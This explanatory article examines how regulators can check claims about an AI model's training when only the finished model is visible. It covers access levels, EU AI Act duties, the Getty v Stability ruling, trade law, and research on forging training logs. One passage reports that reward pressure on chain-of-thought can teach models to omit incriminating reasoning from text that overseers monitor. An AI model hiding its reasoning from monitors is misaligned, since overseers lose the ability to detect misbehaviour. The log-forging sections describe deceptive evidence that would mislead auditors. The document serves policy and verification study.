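# Verifying claims about how an AI model was trained when only the finished model is visible

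## What is a claim about training, and what does a regulator see?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, and its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. A developer sets these weights by training the model. During training, software feeds the model enormous amounts of text and, after each batch, adjusts the weights so that the model predicts such text a little better. A claim about training is a statement about this process, such as which texts were used, how much computing it took or who tested the result.

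Some laws now impose duties that depend on how a model was trained. The European Union's AI Act places extra requirements on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, a class that includes models whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, or FLOP. (A provider is the person or company that places a model on the market.) Often the model was trained in another country. The regulator where the model is used, called the importing regulator, then has only the finished model and whatever the developer has chosen to disclose. The finished model, or artifact, is either a set of weights to download or an online service that answers queries.

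### How a developer makes a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science for policymakers, describes model development in stages. Developers first collect text, much of it from the internet, and remove duplicates and some harmful material. The model then learns from this bulk data in pre-training, which for the largest models takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers shape the model's behaviour by training it further on chosen examples or by using reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. They usually alternate post-training with testing until the results satisfy them, and then release the model. Many developers also add other software, such as filters that block dangerous requests, so a regulator who queries an online service may be examining the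 filter as much as the model.

Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, shows how training time can divide among stages. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the family's 32-billion-weight reasoning model took about 56 days to train on a cluster of 1,024 chips. The main pre-training run took about 44 of those days and covered 5.5 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Two shorter stages, one on selected material and one on long documents, took about two and a half days together, and post-training took nine. The training also branched, because the team ran the selected-material stage twice in parallel and merged the results, then ran the post-training stages several times with different settings.

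Outsiders know all this because the Allen Institute published the data, the code, the training logs and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The Swiss model in *Apertus 1.5* (2026) comes with similar material. Most developers publish far less. *What Carries Forward?* (Ul Islam and Zaman, 2026) scored the public documentation of 41 model releases against 24 requirements on pre-training. The 27 open-weight releases, whose weights anyone can download but whose training materials mostly stay private, met 5.19 requirements on average, and the best met ten. Most gave the size of the training data. None broke the data down by subject area to the standard required, and only two of all 41 releases adequately reported the computing used in the final training run. A low score means that the documentation is thin and is not evidence of what the developer actually did.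 Disclosure does not reliably improve with time either. In 24 comparisons between neighbouring releases in the same family, the score fell in eleven and rose in six.

### Process rules and outcome rules

A process rule is a legal requirement on how a developer makes a model, such as "do not train on works whose owners have opted out". An outcome rule concerns how the finished model behaves, such as "the model must not give users working instructions for a nerve agent".

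An importing regulator can check the nerve-agent rule by querying the model many times and in many ways, wherever it was trained. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of evidence in AI audits, defends this kind of querying as the minimum access any auditor should have, because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system. A clean result is weaker evidence than a bad one, since the next prompt might draw out a prohibited answer where the others failed. Querying may not yield such evidence about the opt-out rule, because two models can give much the same answers even if only one of them learned from opted-out novels.

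Some process rules look like outcome rules because they involve the model's behaviour. One example is a duty to test a model before release. A regulator can run the same test on the finished model, but the result will not show whether the developer ran it before release.

### Levels of access

How much a regulator can learn depends on what it can get at. The later sections use five levels.

| Access | What the regulator can do | Where it usually arises |
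|---|---|---|
| Text outputs only | Send prompts and read the replies | Chatbots and online services |
| Token probabilities | Also see how likely the model rated possible next tokens | Some online services, or by arrangement |
| Full weights | Run the model privately, examine its internal workings, train it further | Open-weight models |
| Weights with checkpoints | Compare the model with its own earlier states | Fully open releases |
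| Developer's records | Read data, logs, computing accounts and test reports; question staff | Audits, or legal compulsion |

The first row is what auditors call black-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes access to token probabilities as "grey-box" and full access to the model's internals as "white-box". Analysts have used token probabilities to work out details of a model's size and architecture that the developer kept private.

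Charnock and colleagues treat information about the model, including its training data, separately from access to the model, and this distinction is the important one for process rules. A regulator can download all of a model's weights and have no record of how it was made, or read the developer's logs without having access to the weights. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, make the same distinction in their chart of what each kind of release discloses. Open weights include the model's parameters and architecture, but not the training data or the training procedure.

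### Five sample claims

A developer might claim that no opted-out works were used to train its model. Website owners can post a file called robots.txt that lists pages automated crawlers should not visit. In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, part of an index that scores AI developers on disclosure, Google answers that its crawler obeys these files and that publishers can use a separate control, Google-Extended, to manage whether their content is used to train future Gemini models. Stanford awarded a point for disclosing the opt-out method, which doesn't require anyone to inspect the training data. Even if the answer is true, it doesn't establish the claim, because a crawler can obey every robots.txt file and still collect an opted-out novel from someone else's site.

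The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) says that its model, which began with 7.1 trillion tokens of pre-training, was trained from scratch. The developers released a checkpoint for every major stage, along with the settings and data mixtures. "Trained from scratch" normally means that the developer started from random weights instead of somebody else's model. A developer could still use the phrase for a model trained on text that another company's model had written. Training on another model's outputs is called distillation.

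A developer may claim that a model's training stayed below a compute threshold. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had used no more than 10^26 FLOP. On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) passed on a clarification that the figure includes post-training. Another participant, Vladimir Nesov, noted that "most" allows for the largest models to have used more. The figure also doesn't show whether any of the models stayed below the European threshold, which is ten times lower.

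The claim that a model "was independently tested before release" can describe months of work or a few days. Charnock and colleagues note that two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The fifth claim is that the model's written reasoning was never penalised in training. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. If the reward in reinforcement learning depends on that text, training may teach the model to leave out whatever lowers the reward, making the reasoning a less reliable guide to what the model is doing. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the safety research group Redwood Research, describes how Anthropic found that a technical error had exposed about 8% of the reasoning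 of Claude Mythos Preview to the reward function. The same error had affected two earlier models and went unnoticed for a long time, during which Anthropic could have made the fifth claim in good faith and been wrong.

The first and last of these claims are the hardest to establish because they are universal. Finding that any number of opted-out books are absent from the training data does not prove "no opted-out works", because a single one that was included would refute it.

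### Three sources of evidence

A regulator can try to infer from the finished model how it was trained. For instance, it might check whether the model predicts the text of a particular book better than would be expected if the book had not been in its training data. This needs no cooperation from the developer, which makes it especially attractive when the developer is in another country. The result is a probability, and its reliability varies greatly from claim to claim.

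Regulators ordinarily work from documents and testimony, such as technical reports, logs, contracts and interviews. These can address all five claims directly, provided they are true. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, point out that users must take a model card, the information sheet that accompanies a published model, at face value, since nothing prevents the publisher from lying. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, list what a full set of training claims would contain, from dataset versions and training scripts to start and end times, and observe that developers rarely tie such claims cryptographically to the model they describe. Even if a developer publishes everything, a sceptic who can afford to repeat the training run generally cannot confirm the recipe that way, because identical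 code and data can yield different weights, as Aguirre and Millet (2024) explain in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*.

Auditors inside the company do better, and could easily have found the error that Redwood Research describes. Redwood thinks that inspecting 100 random samples of what the reward function received would probably have caught it. If 8% of samples carry a fault, the chance that none of 100 random samples has it is 0.92^100, or about 1 in 4,200. But the same inspection would have had less than a 1% chance of finding an earlier error at Anthropic, which affected fewer than 0.01% of samples.

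Sampling also works only on the records an auditor knows about. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels of audit. At the second, auditors spend months with the company, see samples of training logs and computing records, and interview staff, at a cost of perhaps a million dollars or more. The proposal still lists undisclosed training runs among the things such an audit cannot detect. Readers of a published audit may also not see the evidence the auditor saw. The evaluator METR had extensive access when it wrote *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerned the speed of research at the company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. A foreign regulator reading the assessment can see METR's conclusions but has to trust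 METR about much of the evidence behind them.

The remaining source is proof that the developer prepares during training. For example, at each update of the weights, Liu and Sharma's system records short fingerprints of the data and of the model before and after. It chains these records together so that nobody can alter one later without detection, then replays a random selection of updates to check that they produce the recorded results. On a model of two billion weights, this slowed training by a factor of at most 1.19. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a related arrangement for states that distrust each other, in which a data centre that both sides trust re-runs parts of the training. Such proofs could in principle support claims that the finished model alone cannot. But the developer has to start keeping the records before training begins,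 so a regulator who first hears of a model on the day of its release is too late to ask the developer to keep them.

### Error rates and prevalence

Tests on an artifact make mistakes, and the size of a mistake depends on more than the quality of the test. Suppose customs officers walk a sniffer dog past 10,000 suitcases, 100 of which contain contraband. The dog barks at 90 of the 100, so its true-positive rate is 90%. It also barks at 495 of the 9,900 innocent suitcases, a false-positive rate of 5%. The prevalence of contraband, meaning the share of all suitcases that contain it, is 1%. The officers now have 585 suspect suitcases and only 90 of them, about 15%, are guilty. In general:

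share of alarms that are correct = (true-positive rate × prevalence) ÷ (true-positive rate × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

At a border where one suitcase in five holds contraband, the same dog's alarms would be right 82% of the time.

The dog is excellent for a researcher who wants to know what share of suitcases crossing the border contain contraband. It barked at 5.85% of suitcases. Subtracting the 5% false-positive rate and dividing by the difference between the detection and false-positive rates (85 percentage points) gives 1%, the true share. This corrects for the dog's errors across the whole group, so the researcher doesn't need to know which suitcases contained contraband. An officer deciding whether to fine a particular traveller cannot use that correction. If the officer fined everyone whose suitcase made the dog bark, more than five in six of the people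 fined would be innocent.

If the handler demanded a stricter signal, the true-positive rate might fall to 40% and the false-positive rate to 0.1%. About 50 suitcases would then raise an alarm, 40 of them containing contraband, and 60 smugglers would get through. Somebody would also have to show that the false-positive rate is that low. To be 95% confident that it is below 0.1%, the handler would need to test roughly 3,000 suitcases known to contain no contraband without a single false alarm.

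A sniffer dog's bark is still a good reason to open a suitcase, because a search easily settles whether the dog was right. For a claim about training, the closest equivalent is inspecting the developer's records, which may be in a country where the regulator has no power to demand them.

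## May a country set rules for training that took place abroad?

A country has no authority to search a data centre in another country, but it can decide what companies may sell on its own market. Laws on foreign training therefore usually let a provider offer a model only if it made the model in a certain way. The European Union already does this with cosmetics, banning companies from selling products if they relied on animal tests to show that the products were safe. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice held that the ban can cover tests that took place outside the EU, if a company uses the results to show that a product is safe for European buyers. Authorities can apply the ban even if a lipstick tested on rabbits is chemically identical to one that was not, because the seller has to keep a safety report that shows what evidence it relied on.

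Rules on training data raise a further difficulty because copyright is territorial. The law of the place where someone copies a novel normally governs the copying. If a developer copies the novel in Texas and American courts find this lawful, a European rule against the resulting model penalizes conduct that was legal where it happened.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model (one that can perform a wide range of tasks) on the EU market, wherever they are based. This includes offering the model through an online service or offering its weights for download. The duties below took effect in August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

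| Duty | Article | Who owes it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation on the model, its training and its testing, and give it to authorities on request | 53(1)(a) | All providers, except those of open-source models without systemic risk |
| Give information to companies that build products on the model | 53(1)(b) | The same |
| Have a policy to comply with EU copyright law, including opt-outs | 53(1)(c) | All providers |
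| Publish a summary of the training content | 53(1)(d) | All providers |
| Appoint an authorised representative in the EU | 54 | Providers outside the EU, with the same open-source exception |
| Evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, maintain cybersecurity | 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk, the most capable class |

Much of the technical documentation that providers must write covers the training process, including their methods and main design choices, where the data came from and how they selected it, and how much computing and energy the training took. The public gets only the summary. The European Commission's template for it asks providers to name the large public datasets they used and to list the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content scraped. A novelist can learn from this list that a developer scraped her publisher's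 website, but not whether the pages it used included her novel.

The authorised representative gives the EU someone within its territory to deal with. Representatives must check that the provider has drawn up the documentation, keep a copy for ten years and hand it over on a reasoned request. If they have reason to think the provider is breaching its duties, they must resign and tell the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. But representatives depend on the provider for most of what they know, so they may be unable to tell whether even a complete file is true.

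Article 55 goes further by requiring providers to assess risks that arise while they develop the model, as well as risks from its use. Their cybersecurity duty extends to the model's physical infrastructure, which may be outside the EU, for example in Nevada. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents and fine providers for breaches.

### The dispute over recital 106

Recitals are introductory passages that explain the purposes of an EU law. According to Recital 106 of the AI Act, any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market should comply with the copyright duty, wherever the copying for its training took place. The stated purpose is to stop providers from gaining an advantage in the EU by applying lower copyright standards elsewhere.

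EU law allows companies to copy lawfully accessible works for data mining unless the owner has opted out. Suppose a French author has opted out on her website, but a developer in Texas copies her novel from the site anyway to train a model. The copying took place in America, so it did not infringe EU copyright. Whether the developer breaches Article 53 by offering the model in France depends on how much legal force the recital has.

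On the narrow reading, the article does not cover training abroad. It requires a policy to comply with EU copyright law, and that law does not apply to someone who copies a novel in Texas. Recitals are not binding, and the Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that nobody can rely on one to depart from the actual provisions of a law.

The broad reading treats the copyright policy as a condition of sale, like the ban on animal-tested cosmetics. The article specifically mentions opt-outs and does not limit the duty to copying in Europe. Developers train most of the leading models elsewhere, so a duty confined to European copying would miss nearly all of them, even though the Act expressly covers foreign providers. The broad reading is the better argument, since a court can use a recital to settle a point on which the article is silent.

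Even under the broad reading, the provider owes the duty to the regulator, and breaching it does not make the copying in Texas an infringement for which the author in this example can sue. The duty is also to have a policy, so a provider may meet it and still miss some opt-outs. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025 and Meta refused to sign, adds some detail. For example, signatories commit to use crawlers that obey robots.txt files, although those files do not protect copies on other people's sites.

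LexBlog reports that in March 2026 the European Parliament asked for more, adopting non-binding recommendations that included fair payment for creators whose work generative AI uses and a new market for licensing that work.

### Getty Images v Stability AI

English law has no equivalent of Article 53, and the photograph agency Getty Images tried to use a much older rule about imports to challenge training done abroad. It sued Stability AI, an English company, over Stable Diffusion, a model that produces images from written descriptions. Getty alleged that Stability had scraped millions of its photographs without permission and trained the model on them. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith of the High Court of Justice gave judgment in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* in November 2025.

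By then Getty had dropped the claim about training, accepting that there was no evidence that anybody had trained the model in the United Kingdom. Stability's nationality did not help Getty, because liability depends on where the copying takes place. According to the judgment, Stability gave researchers from a university group in Germany remote access to computers it rented from Amazon. SiliconANGLE (2025) quotes the judge's remark that Getty might be able to bring a training claim where the model "was in fact trained".

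Getty also dropped its claim about images the model had produced, because Stability had blocked the prompts in question, and its claim about database rights, which depended on the other two. It had pursued these claims through a trial that lasted most of June 2025. The High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), a later ruling on the form of the court's order, dismissed the primary infringement and database claims. The judge insisted that the order record how Getty had abandoned them, so that nobody could suggest the court had decided them.

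The remaining copyright claim was about importing. The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 makes it unlawful to import or deal in an "infringing copy" in the course of business. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, Getty had to prove that Stability had imported the model or dealt in it, that the model was both an "article" and an "infringing copy", and that Stability knew this or had reason to believe it. Under section 27(3), an imported article is an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. One example is a record pressed abroad without permission.

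Getty argued that Stability could not have made Stable Diffusion's weights without copying Getty's photographs, and that making the weights in London would have been an infringement. It did not argue that the model contained any of the photographs. In effect, Getty was asking the court to read section 27(3) as a process rule.

The judge agreed with Getty that an article can be something intangible, such as a model. But she held that the model was not an infringing copy because it "does not store any of those Copyright Works". Popple and Acton, of the law firm Taylor Wessing, explain that the import provisions cover dealings in an article that is itself a copy, not a process that may involve infringement but ends in something else. Getty's concession was therefore decisive. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that another case could end differently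 if there were evidence that a model did contain copies. A Munich court has already found that an OpenAI model had memorised song lyrics.

Getty won a limited ruling on trade marks because early versions of the model had produced images with imitations of its watermarks. That claim concerned what the model produced for British users, so it did not matter where the model was trained. Popple and Acton note that Getty still had to pay 69.4% of Stability's costs.

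The judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the import claim, calling it a novel question of law on which reasonable lawyers may differ. Getty's central ground is that Parliament defined "infringing copy" in section 27 and did not require the article to be a copy. It says the judge wrongly took the ordinary meaning of "copy" from a different section. It also says she was wrong to read "making" as producing the finished record of information, when the word should include the whole development of the model. In her view, section 27 does not cover a process whose product is not an infringing copy. Getty calls this circular, because the question was whether the product is an infringing copy.

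The main argument against Getty's reading is that it would cover too much. Popple and Acton warn that it could make it unlawful to import an article whose maker had benefited from an infringing work anywhere in the production process, provided the importer had the necessary knowledge. Stability may also ask the Court of Appeal to reconsider whether an intangible model is an article.

In 2026, the law firm Pinsent Masons reported in *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* that Getty would put its case to the Court of Appeal that week. Popple and Acton had expected a decision one to two months after the hearing. The High Court's reading is the law unless the Court of Appeal reverses it.

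A victory for Getty would still leave a large gap, because it might not cover the web version of Stable Diffusion. Downloading the model brings its weights into Britain, but the web version keeps them on a server abroad and sends only images. Popple and Acton think the web version would presumably not infringe, which would give Stability a way round the ruling. The EU avoids this problem because its duties depend on offering the model to Europeans, whether or not the weights enter the EU.

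### The British market-access option

Parliament could close the gap by passing a new law, and the UK government has considered proposing one. It consulted the public on copyright and AI between December 2024 and February 2025, and 81% of respondents preferred always requiring developers to get a licence to train on copyright works. That figure is a poor guide to public opinion, since many people submitted template responses written by interested organisations.

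The UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an impact assessment that accompanied the March report, describes "market access" measures that would extend this option to foreign models. Anyone who offered a model in the UK would need to have followed UK copyright law when training it, wherever the training took place. The government could do this by changing the law on infringing imports or by regulating the sale of models as the EU does. The measures would matter a great deal because the government knows of no frontier models being trained in British data centres.

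This rule would be stricter than the EU's. A developer can satisfy EU law by leaving out works whose owners have objected. The UK has no general exception for commercial data mining, so the developer would usually need permission for each work, even if its owner had never said anything about AI. According to the assessment, it is doubtful that developers could even list every copyright work they used, and the government would probably need new powers to demand information, and perhaps a new regulator.

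The government decided for now not to change the law on models developed abroad. It feared that some providers would delay their models, restrict their features or leave the British market. That could harm the many British start-ups that build their products on foreign models. Creators might not gain either, because a provider that withdraws a model has no reason to buy British licences for it.

The evidence for this warning is weak. The assessment's example is Meta's decision in 2024 not to release a version of its Llama model in the EU, which Meta blamed on unpredictable regulation. That was a year before the AI Act's duties for such models took effect, and the assessment acknowledges that providers have not withdrawn their leading models from the EU in response to its transparency rules. But publishing a summary is far cheaper than licensing an entire training set, so this does not show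 that providers would accept the British proposal. The government also lacked good figures on what the licences would cost compared with what providers earn in the UK. It found that the market in training data was worth about 1% of global investment in AI in 2024, but developers were then using a great deal of material without paying for it.

Rules that only require disclosure are less demanding for foreign developers. California's Assembly Bill 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a summary of the data behind generative AI systems that they offer to Californians. They must state whether the data includes copyrighted material and whether they bought or licensed the data. The law applies wherever the training took place, but does not forbid the use of any particular work. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in the same month, covers conduct abroad that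 affects the Korean market or Korean users. It requires foreign companies above a certain size to appoint a representative in Korea, much as the EU does. The UK government hopes that disclosures made under EU and Californian rules will help British rights holders too.

### Production methods in trade law

A condition of sale can also be a barrier to trade, and members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have agreed to limit such barriers. Trade lawyers refer to how a product is made as its "process and production methods". They have argued for decades about rules on methods that leave no trace in the product, such as catching tuna in nets that also drown dolphins.

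The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which covers goods, requires a country to treat imports no less favourably than "like" domestic products. WTO tribunals judge likeness by physical properties, uses, consumers' tastes and tariff classification, to determine how closely the products compete. Two models that behave alike are probably like products, even if they were trained on different data. A government could reply that customers care what a model was trained on, and the UK government suggests that some businesses may avoid AI products they believe to infringe copyright. Even if the products are alike, a country may distinguish between them as long as it does not put imports as a group at a disadvantage. The EU can point out that its copyright duty applies equally to the French developer Mistral and to OpenAI.

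Earlier tribunals were more hostile to rules of this kind. In the early 1990s the United States banned tuna from Mexico because Mexican fleets killed too many dolphins. A GATT panel ruled against the ban in 1991 because dolphin deaths did not affect tuna as a product and because, in its view, the United States could not use the agreement's exceptions to protect animals outside its jurisdiction. In 1994 a second panel objected to using trade bans to force other governments to change their policies. The GATT's members never adopted either report, but people still raise the panels' objections.

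The WTO's Appellate Body, then its highest tribunal, was more permissive in the *Shrimp–Turtle* case of 1998. The United States had banned shrimp from countries that did not make their fishing fleets use trapdoors through which sea turtles could escape. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained. The Appellate Body held that a measure is not excluded from the general exceptions merely because it makes market access depend on other countries' policies. It declined to decide whether the exceptions have a territorial limit, finding that the United States had a sufficient connection to the turtles because they were endangered and migrated through American waters.

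The United States still lost, because of how it had applied the ban. It had required other countries to adopt essentially its own programme and had turned away shrimp caught with the right equipment if the country of origin lacked a certificate. It had also negotiated seriously with some governments and not with others. After the United States agreed to accept programmes of comparable effectiveness and made real efforts to negotiate, a challenge to the ban from Malaysia failed in 2001.

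A rule on training data could run into the same problem. According to the UK government, an Indian working paper of December 2025 proposed a compulsory licence that would let developers train on any lawfully accessed work in return for payment. An importing country that accepted only an opt-out system would shut out a model trained under that scheme, even though authors had been paid. To follow *Shrimp–Turtle*, the country would have to consider whether the Indian system protected authors comparably well.

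The general exceptions offer several possible defences. One covers measures needed to enforce domestic laws that are consistent with the GATT, expressly including copyright law. It fits a ban on pirated records better than a ban on models, because the importing country's copyright law may not cover copying that took place in Texas. A rule on safety testing could rely on the exception for human life and health. Another exception covers public morals. In a 2014 case about an EU ban on seal products, the Appellate Body accepted the EU's moral concern about how hunters kill seals, but found that the EU had not applied its exemption for Inuit hunters fairly.

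The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade also requires that a mandatory technical rule restrict trade no more than is necessary for a legitimate aim. The agreement defines such rules as covering product characteristics "or their related processes and production methods", and lawyers disagree about whether a method that leaves no trace in the product is "related" to it. The definition does cover labelling requirements. In a dispute over the American "dolphin-safe" label, the Appellate Body treated the conditions for using the label as a technical rule.

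Nobody can tell from a can of tuna whether dolphins died in the catch, so the US dolphin-safe label relied on statements from ships' captains and, in some fisheries, independent observers. Mexico complained to the World Trade Organization that its fleet faced stricter demands than others. The United States won in 2018, after it had adjusted the evidence it required to the risk to dolphins in each fishery. An importing country's regulator could similarly defend its demands for training records by asking for more where the risk is greater.

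### Is a model a good or a service?

This assumes that a model is a good rather than a service. Weights on an imported hard disk probably count as goods, while a subscription to a chatbot on a foreign server looks like a service. Weights that a customer downloads are harder to classify, and WTO members have disagreed since the 1990s about how to treat digital products that cross borders electronically.

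Whether a model counts as a good or a service matters because the WTO's agreement on services is looser than its rules on goods. A country owes foreign services equal treatment only in the sectors where it has promised this, subject to any limits it listed when it made the promise. The general exceptions for services do not mention copyright, although they protect measures that enforce other lawful domestic rules. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade does not apply to services. An importing country might therefore have more freedom to regulate a model offered as a chatbot than the same model offered as a download.

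### Territory and coercion

Defenders of conditions of sale argue that nobody has to enter a foreign market, and that a country may refuse products whose manufacture harms interests it is entitled to protect. The Court of Justice took a similar view in 2011, when it allowed the EU to charge airlines for all of a flight's emissions, including those outside European airspace, because the flight took off or landed in the EU.

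The objection about coercion is stronger for models than it was for shrimp. A fishing company can put turtle trapdoors on only the boats that supply America. A developer usually trains one large model for the whole world, so it cannot leave a novel out of the training data just for Europe. It can train a second model at great expense, stay out of Europe or follow the European rule everywhere. If several large markets adopt incompatible rules, it may be unable to satisfy them all with one model.

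The training's connection to the importing country also varies. France has an obvious interest in whether a developer in Texas respected a French author's opt-out, but much less interest in whether it respected a Brazilian author's. Recital 106 does not distinguish between the two cases.

A government that thought such a rule went too far could bring a complaint at the WTO, but might not get a final decision. The losing government can block a panel's ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has had too few members to hear new appeals since December 2019.

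## Why do finished weights not reveal their whole history?

Training turns data, code and random numbers into weights. Working backwards from the weights is much harder, because different training runs can produce the same weights. For example, the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 model takes up about 64 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, while the 5.5 trillion tokens of its main training run come to roughly 20 terabytes of text. There are far more possible collections of text that size than possible sets of weights, so some different collections must produce identical models.

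The counting argument doesn't show that anyone could find two such collections, or that one of them would look lawful. Researchers have argued about this since 2021, mostly by studying single training steps.

### One step of training

After each batch of examples, the training software moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the model's errors on that batch. This is called gradient descent:

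new weights = old weights − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) ÷ n

Here n is the number of examples in the batch, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Each g is the gradient for one example, which measures how steeply the error on that example rises as each weight increases. Only the average of the gradients affects the weights.

Suppose a tiny model predicts taxi fares as a rate times the distance, plus a flat charge. It has two weights, and training starts with the rate at 1 and the flat charge at 0. If the error is half the square of (prediction − fare), the gradient is (prediction − fare) × distance for the rate and (prediction − fare) for the flat charge. Here are two batches with no ride in common:

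| Batch | Distance | Prediction | Fare | Gradient for rate | Gradient for flat charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 km | 1 | 3 | −2 | −2 |
| A | 3 km | 3 | 4 | −3 | −1 |
| B | 2 km | 2 | 4 | −4 | −2 |
| B | 1 km | 1 | 2 | −1 | −1 |

In both batches, the gradients average −2.5 for the rate and −1.5 for the flat charge. With a learning rate of 0.1, either batch moves the rate to 1.25 and the flat charge to 0.15, so nobody can tell from the new weights which batch the model learned from.

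If a batch contained a single ride, that ride could be recovered from the gradients. Dividing the gradient for the rate by the gradient for the flat charge gives the distance, and the fare follows from that. With two rides, the two distances and two fares make four unknowns, and two equations can't determine them uniquely.

### Forging a training history

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, showed how a dishonest developer could exploit the fact that finished weights don't reveal their whole history. They studied "unlearning", which means removing the influence of particular data from a model, for example after someone asks a company to erase their personal data. The surest method is to retrain the model without the data, but this is expensive, so a developer might prefer to keep the old model and pretend to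 have retrained it.

Suppose the developer has a log of the original training that lists the checkpoints and the batch used between each consecutive pair. A verifier can test any step by training from one checkpoint on the listed batch and checking whether the result is close enough to the next checkpoint. To hide that a photograph was used, the developer takes each batch that contained it, tries many random batches without it, and replaces the original in the log with whichever gives the most similar step. This substitution, which Thudi and colleagues call forging, changes the log but not the weights.

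Forging works better with large batches because the averages of large samples tend to be alike. Thudi and colleagues proved that if two datasets are drawn at random from the same source, the probability that one can forge the other approaches 1 as the batches grow, for any error tolerance above zero. When they tested this on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, using batches of 1,000 images, the forged steps differed from the recorded checkpoints by only about 10^-6. They concluded that neither the final weights nor the sequence of checkpoints can prove that a developer left out particular data, so an auditor has to examine the training process itself.

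Membership inference is a statistical test of whether given data were used to train a model. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) shows that a developer could use a forged log to dispute a positive result. Kong and colleagues forged such logs for at least 98.8% of the training images in a standard set of handwritten digits and 87.8% in a set of small colour photographs, but could not do so for outliers, images unlike the rest of the data.

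### How close must the match be?

*zkUnlearner* (2025) calls a forgery exact if the two steps are identical and approximate if they differ slightly. Thudi and colleagues produced approximate forgeries, which their critics argue a careful verifier would reject.

The strictest verifier accepts no difference. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) gives conditions under which no other batch could have produced exactly the same step. Every checkpoint sampled in its experiments met them, including some that the earlier method had counted as forgeable. Small errors also grew during later training until the final models were noticeably different. In a talk on the paper, Baluta presented the test as a way for courts to resolve copyright disputes over training data "beyond reasonable doubt".

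A check that allowed no difference between the original and recomputed weights would fail honest developers too. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Graphics chips order the additions for speed, and repeating a training step on the same data often gives slightly different weights. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured this honest error on four small networks and compared it with the error from forging. The comparison depends on the number format. Float32 stores each number in 32 bits, while float16 and bfloat16 use 16, with bfloat16 keeping the fewest significant digits.

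| Format | Largest honest error | Error from forging a whole batch | Error from forging one example in a batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | About 10^-6 | At least 10,000 times larger | From 10 to nearly 100,000 times larger |
| float16 | About 7 × 10^-5 | At least 10,000 times larger | Also varied widely |
| bfloat16 | About 6 × 10^-4 | About 100 times larger | From about equal to 10 times larger |

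Suliman and colleagues conclude that a verifier who knows the honest error can catch existing forgeries. Their conclusion is convincing for forgeries that replace whole batches, but less so for a developer hiding one novel, who needs to replace only a few examples at a time. Forgeries are also hardest to spot in bfloat16, the number format developers commonly use to train large language models. The largest network in the experiments had fewer than six million weights, so the margins may not be the same for a model thousands of times larger.

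The verifier also has to know what hardware the developer used. Suliman and colleagues describe a verifier who sets the tolerance at 10^-8, the error that an honest log would show on the verifier's own chip. An honest log from a different chip could be off by 10^-6 and fail. Raising the tolerance to accept that log also makes it easier for a forged log to pass.

Exact forgeries would pass a check however small its error tolerance. Suliman and colleagues proved that exact forgeries of single examples are impossible in a common type of simple network. For batches, they proved that infinitely many can exist if the network's first layer is narrow compared with the batch. But these usually contain invalid data, such as images with pixel values outside the permitted range, and no one has an efficient way to find valid ones.

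Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, add that even approximate forgeries are rare. Under certain assumptions, the share of possible data points whose gradients match a given gradient to within ε shrinks at least as fast as ε^((d−r)/2), where d is the number of values that describe a data point and r is the number of directions in which changing the data barely changes the gradient. If d − r is 20, dividing ε by 100 divides this bound by 10^20. Dixit and colleagues argue that forgers would therefore need strange data, which auditors could detect.

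That argument fails when the data contain duplicates. Suppose a developer scraped a novel from its author's website against her wishes and later bought a licensed copy of the same text. Swapping one copy for the other in the log gives exactly the same step at any precision, and the replacement looks normal. Even a flawless test of whether the novel was in the training data could not show whether the developer had used it lawfully. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) likewise notes that membership inference supports a claim about what was in a dataset but not a claim about authorisation.

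All these defences against forging also need a log. A regulator with only the finished weights has no training steps to replay, so even if the critics' results are correct, they do not help the regulator.

### Undetectable backdoors

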